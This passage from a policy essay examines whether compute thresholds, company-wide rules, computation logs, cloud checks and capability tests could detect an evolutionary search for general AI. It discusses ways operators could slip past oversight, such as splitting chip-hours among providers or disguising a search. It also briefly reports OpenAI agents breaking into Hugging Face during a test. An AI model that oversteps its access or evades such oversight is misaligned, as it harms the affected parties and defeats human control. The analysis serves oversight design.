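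The tests might also show nothing until late in the search, just as IQ tests on bacteria would have given no sign that evolution would later produce intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues note that AI researchers took many years to recognise the potential of deep neural networks. An inspector could likewise examine the crucial candidate and see nothing unusual about it.

Authorities may have little time to act even after a clear warning. The human line separated from that of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, about 1 per cent of the time since the first animals with neurons appeared. If a search with 1,000 generations followed the same pattern, a candidate as clever as the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees would appear about ten generations before the end. Authorities would then have ten days to respond if each generation took a day, or an hour and 40 minutes if each took ten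 minutes. An engineered search need not keep to this proportion, but the example shows why monthly inspections might come too late.

Software could respond faster, by pausing the search whenever a candidate scored above a set level. The operator would have to build this in beforehand and choose a test on which dangerous candidates would score above that level. But the search would already have created and run the candidate that triggered the pause. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ask whether a search can find useful candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a first exercise, they suggest a search that discovers as many different behaviours as possible without ever testing a controller that crashes into a wall.

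## Do compute rules count a search, and what else could?

Authorities who found a large search in time would still need a law that applied to it. Most current and proposed compute thresholds apply to models, so whether they cover a search depends on how much of its computation each rule assigns to a single model.

A search might run ten generations of 1,000 candidates, with each candidate using 10^22 FLOP, including its test. The whole search would use 10^26 FLOP, although no single model would account for more than 10^22. If each generation's candidates ran in parallel on 29 H100s each, a generation would take ten days and the search would take 100, using 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts.

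A lawyer could defend three figures for the computation behind the winner, the highest 10,000 times the lowest. The lowest counts only the winner's own training, which took 10^22 FLOP. If each candidate inherited its parent's weights and trained them further, a second figure adds the training of the winner's nine ancestors, for a total of 10^23. The third figure, 10^26, also includes the discarded candidates, because the outer loop needed their scores to find the winner.

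### The EU's AI Act

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its Recital 111, an explanatory passage that Heim and Koessler quote, includes in that total all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

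Compute used to generate data therefore counts. Compute used to run simulated training environments probably does too, since a simulator produces the experience that a candidate learns from, but the recital does not mention it. Including it could greatly increase the total. In POET, for example, the networks accounted for very little of the computation.

The rules are less clear about compute used on discarded candidates. A search is a method for producing a capable model, which is a reason to count all of its compute. But the recital refers to the capabilities of "the model", and each discarded candidate was a different model. Neither the recital nor the article that sets the threshold mentions failed candidates.

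Testing raises a similar problem. Testing a finished chatbot only measures what it can do, but an outer loop uses candidates' test scores to choose which ones have offspring, so its testing improves later models. A compute rule could count the same operations in one case and not in the other.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers add a lower figure, a rough test that treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. On the narrowest count, the winner of the example search used a tenth of that. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually general. A successful search for general AI would produce such a model, but someone would have to notice how general it was before the exception could be applied.

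The guidelines also have a rule of thumb for people who modify someone else's model: they become the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training. Suppose a search began with an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator would become a provider by adding more than 10^24 FLOP. Training the winner took a hundredth of that threshold and the whole search took 100 times the threshold, so the operator's status depends on how much of the search counts.

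In any case, a search could finish before most of the Act's duties applied, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act might still apply to an operator who then used the winning model privately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis by the lawyer Pistillo, who found that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions.

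### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition refers to one original training run and does not mention generated data, testing or discarded candidates. On the most natural reading, the winning candidate's total is 10^22 FLOP, or 10^23 if it inherited weights.

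Even if a court counted the whole search, the total would be exactly 10^26, and the threshold is met only above 10^26. The operator would need to train one more candidate to exceed it.

The winner might also fall outside the definition of a foundation model, which requires training on a broad data set. An AI-GA that learned in environments it made itself might never use a data set in the ordinary sense. A court could treat the environments as data, but the legislature was evidently thinking of models that learn from large collections of text and images.

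SB 53 counts a reused model's earlier training towards the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by how much computing a person has used or intends to use. Someone who downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and used another 10^22 to search for improvements would have a frontier model without clearly being a frontier developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

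### The treaty draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has the broadest definition of training. It covers search methods as well as gradient-based ones, and it explicitly includes large searches over a model's settings if they also update its weights. An evolutionary search for neural networks would therefore count as training, whatever algorithm the outer loop used.

Its numerical limits still apply to a training run, and an operator could argue that 10,000 separately trained candidates are 10,000 runs. Each run would then use exactly 10^22 FLOP, and training needs approval only above that level. If the whole search counts as one run, it uses 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times the 10^24 threshold for the ban.

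The draft treats reused models more simply, setting a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of an existing model instead of adding up the earlier training. This would not stop very small searches. The model merging by Akiba and colleagues took only about 10^19 operations. FunSearch never changed its language model's weights, so its search was not training as the draft defines it.

| Rule | Winner alone (10^22) | Winner and ancestors (10^23) | Whole search (10^26) |
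|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model (10^23) | Below | At the line | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (10^25) | Below | Below | Above |
| SB 53 (10^26) | Below | Below | At the line |
| Treaty draft, approval (10^22) | At the line | Above | Above |
| Treaty draft, ban (10^24) | Below | Below | Above |

Scher and colleagues' draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. A 16-chip cluster outside those facilities would need about 500 years to run the example search, so finishing in 100 days would take about 1,800 such clusters. Inspectors who could see what the monitored chips were doing would have a good chance of spotting the search, even if lawyers still disagreed about how many runs it contained.

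The EU and California have no such backstop. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' own figures for training computation and have no independent technical way to check them. An operator who believed that discarded candidates did not count would report 10^22 FLOP, and the figure would look unremarkable.

These gaps partly reflect how people trained models when the rules were written. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training used to take 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training computation, so adding pre-training and post-training gave a reasonable total. Developers now also use a lot of computation to generate data, to train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation) and to train the models that grade answers, and rules often leave this out. In the example search, the winner's own training is 0.01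 per cent of the search's total computation.

Lawmakers could amend the rules to count discarded candidates, but they would then have to decide which experiments belong to which model. An AI company also runs thousands of experiments and uses the results to design its next product. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. If the rest counted towards the released models, their compute totals would rise about tenfold, assuming spending is proportional to the number of operations. The thresholds would then cover many more models, even though the models themselves would be the same.

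### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, which is even less than the EU counts, for three reasons. The research linking computation to performance is about pre-training, fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 per cent as much computation, and many different developers fine-tune the same model, so somebody would have to keep updating the total. They acknowledge that later improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would.

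They argue for thresholds as a first filter, which doesn't need an exact count of computation because more precise tests follow. They also want the filter to make companies put enough effort into understanding the risks. They argue that developers cannot easily evade a threshold, because using less computation generally produces a weaker model. They say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but a search looks for a better architecture or algorithm.

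Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejected compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. Ansari's *Beyond Training* summarises her view that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore what people can get out of a model by running it differently. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper raises relevant problems but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them.

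Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger for ordinary large models, since a crude filter followed by careful tests can work well. But the filter fails badly when it misses a model that needs testing, because nobody then tests it. It could miss the winner of a search if that winner used as little computation as many models that nobody worries about.

Ansari also describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more inference. A search can automate all four by trying many combinations and keeping the best.

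Much of the political argument in 2026 was about how high the compute threshold should be. Researchers led by Erben had recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, according to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for American rules.

Sam McCandlish gave Anthropic's reasons in December. According to IT之家, he argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site during a test. He described SB 53's 10^26 figure as a starting point and expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

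EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold because rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than startups and independent developers. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. In October he had criticised a draft bill by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but expected the draft to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

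Sacks is right that a fixed line reaches more firms as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But the comparison with 10^27 overstates the gap if some of the world's most capable models used less than 10^26. Anthropic's June framework would also exempt most startups, because it would cover only developers that train a model above the line and either have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

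People who wanted stronger rules also criticized the October draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that AI safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make little difference to the example search. The winner's own training is still 1,000 times below the lower threshold, while the whole search is ten times above it and already at the edge of the higher one. Whether the whole search counts therefore matters much more than which of these two thresholds applies, but Anthropic's framework has no rule for what to count.

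### Rules for whole companies

A regulator could avoid the counting problem by deciding which companies to supervise instead of which models. It would not have to assign the computation to a particular model or decide how to treat discarded candidates. A company would know in advance whether the rules applied, even if it did not know what its search would find.

Anthropic's framework would make evolutionary search partly visible. A covered company must publish risk reports every six months on all its public models and on any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The reports must address loss of control and automated research, among other risks. An independent evaluator must review them and have access to the company's most capable models. An AI company that ran a search alongside its normal business would therefore have to report a dangerous model the search produced once it used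 or sold that model. It would not have to list its experiments, so the search itself could remain unreported.

A laboratory that did nothing but search would escape the rules completely. Renting chips for the example search costs $100 million to $210 million, far below $1 billion a year, and the laboratory might have no revenue and no model above 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers could drop the test for a large model and supervise every company that spent more than $100 million a year on AI research. This would catch the example search, but not one of 10^25 FLOP, which costs $10 million to $21 million. A spending threshold low enough to catch the smaller one would also cover many companies with no interest in general AI, which would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

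A company could also move a search into a subsidiary or pay a contractor to run it. SB 53 already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, and a spending test could add up their spending in the same way. Contractors are harder to cover, because the company that benefits from the search may not own the business that runs it.

No spending test could cover the cheapest searches that reuse pretrained models. Lou and colleagues, for example, improved a map-dividing algorithm for $6 to $11. A rule that applies to whole companies would cover such a search only if the operator were already large for other reasons.

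### Logs and public reports of research computation

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to account for all the computation a company uses. Dean and Larsen designed it to check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down, but it would also reveal a search.

Each company would keep a database of everything its chips did, measured in chip-hours. The entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It would also link to any other jobs the job started and to any AI agent that started it.

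These links matter most for a search. In the example, an auditor would see one long-running job that started 1,000 others every ten days, always after the previous batch had finished. The auditor could then read that job's code to confirm that this was a search. The database would capture the discarded candidates, the tests and the generation of data, but not the original training of a model that the company had downloaded, because that happened elsewhere.

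The company would next sort its jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen include experiments on algorithms, data generation, the training of better models, and any inference that supports this work. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of their illustrations, research on capabilities uses 64 per cent of a company's computation and serving customers uses 19 per cent.

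The public would learn little about a particular search from these percentages. A 10^26 FLOP search might cost less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI spends on experiments, so it would not be noticeable in the 64 per cent. Only the auditor, who can see the individual entries, could find it.

A dishonest company might label the search as something harmless. To discourage this, Dean and Larsen would require each report to describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would have to draw these at random, weighted by how much computation each project used. If the disguised search made up 5 per cent of the computation outside that category, at least one of the 30 draws would pick it with a probability of 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent. At 1 per cent, the probability is 26 per cent for one report and 88 per cent over the seven reports covering a 100-day search.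 These figures assume that the company draws the projects honestly and that a reader recognises the search from its description.

Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will use outside computing that never enters the database, or misclassify work on capabilities. They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They propose starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53 and later moving to financial disclosures or regulations that punish false statements.

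Companies would have to build the logging system, pay auditors and let outsiders see some of their most valuable secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how protecting such secrets can limit what the public learns. METR had unusually deep access to the company and freely published its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government auditor could see the secret material without publishing it, but would still have to interpret it.

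Some companies have begun to offer parts of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computation, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also sets out a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes such evaluators among five principles for legislation. An evaluator could ask what the 29,000 chips were doing. But this approach may miss a new laboratory with rented chips, because it covers only companies that agree to it or that a law can reach.

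### Checks by cloud and model providers

Cloud companies could watch for searches by laboratories that are too new or too small to fall under the other rules. Banks already check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and Egan and Heim have proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out chips. In Ansari's summary, the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

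This would catch the example search more reliably than a threshold for models, because it works the same way whether a customer trains one model or 10,000. The search uses about 70 million chip-hours. A warning at 7 million would come after ten days, at the end of the first of ten generations. The provider would not know that the customer was running a search, but it could ask the customer to explain the work.

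An operator could avoid the warning by dividing the chip-hours evenly among 20 providers, unless the providers pooled their records. Pooling would let competitors, or a government office, see much of what every large customer was doing. Operators who own their chips would avoid the warning either way.

The US had rules of this kind under Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also imposed reporting duties for clusters that had fast connections between chips and could exceed 10^20 operations per second. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s running at full power, so a 29,000-chip search would not have qualified. The connection requirement would also have excluded many population searches, because their candidates exchange so little data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

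An operator who runs a search on someone else's language model may do little computing of their own but send the model thousands of prompts. Training thresholds don't cover these searches, but overseeing inference could reveal them. Ansari's *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Fifteen of them build on tools that commercial providers already use, but Ansari expects them to work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

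Checking customers' prompts for evolutionary searches would greatly reduce their privacy. Checks on training involve a few large customers who book chips for weeks, whereas checks on inference would have to cover an enormous number of small, automated requests. Checks on inference would also miss any search that used a downloaded model.

A narrower duty would apply to companies that sell evolutionary search as a service. Google already records each experiment and program change that customers make with AlphaEvolve, so requiring it to keep these records and report customers' searches for better AI systems would add little to its work. But customers who wanted to hide their searches could switch to a free alternative.

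### Testing what a search finds

A capability test does not depend on how anyone counted the computation. If the winning model can design a biological weapon or carry out AI research, it doesn't matter whether producing it took 10^22 FLOP or 10^26. Anthropic's framework allows for a later switch to a capability threshold, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Heim and Koessler would use such tests only after the first filter, because they take substantial resources and require an existing model. In a search with 10,000 candidates, someone would have to choose which ones to test. If a thorough test takes 10^21 FLOP, testing every candidate would take 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much as the search itself. Testing only the best candidate in each generation would be feasible, at 10^22 FLOP, but it would miss a dangerous candidate that did poorly on the outer loop's own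 test.

A short examination can also underestimate a model. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that standard tests limit how much computation an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. An inspector who tested a thousand candidates under a low limit might pass one that could do much more under a higher limit. The operator could then run that model with more computation, since 29,000 chips would become available as soon as the search ended.

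Tests are most useful when another rule has already led the authorities to the search. A company with detailed logs could show an inspector which candidates survived and how their scores changed. A developer who merged two downloaded models at home would have nobody to submit the result to, unless the law required everyone to test every model before sharing it. That requirement would heavily burden thousands of people who publish harmless models.

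### Limits on research

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to enforce, such as research on more efficient training or on training across many sites. Barnett's proposal to restrict research on distributed training is narrower. Such limits could stop a search before it had used much computation, and could slow the efficiency gains that reduce the computation later searches need.

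Restrictions on this kind of research are very hard to verify. AutoML-Zero's largest runs took no more operations than one H100 can do in about 30 hours, and a researcher could test new ideas for an outer loop with even less computing. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and monitoring what known researchers work on. They could probably stop a large company from running such a programme openly, but a few people with a small cluster could continue in private.

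A ban would do serious harm to science because the same outer loop serves many purposes. FunSearch looked for mathematical objects, Lou and colleagues improved an algorithm for maps, and Peng and colleagues looked for better AI models. All three had a language model rewrite programs and kept the best ones, so a ban on the method would stop them all. A ban on searches whose candidates are themselves learning systems would allow the work on mathematics and maps, but it would still have covered POET and architecture search, which posed no danger. It could also block some safety work, such as the experiment with copied searches that Ecoffet and colleagues propose.

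A ban on publishing would be easier to enforce, since journal articles are public. It would slow the spread of improvements to anyone who wanted to repeat a search. But regulators read the same papers, which are how outsiders know how much the computation needed for architecture search has fallen. Without them, a government might keep using a threshold long after companies had learned to do the same work with far less computation.

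In his principles, Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development but wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people in charge. If AI agents ran a search for general AI, it could fall under such a limit, depending on the law's wording. Inspectors would have to find out how much of the work people still directed. They could learn this from a company's logs and staff, but not from its total computation.
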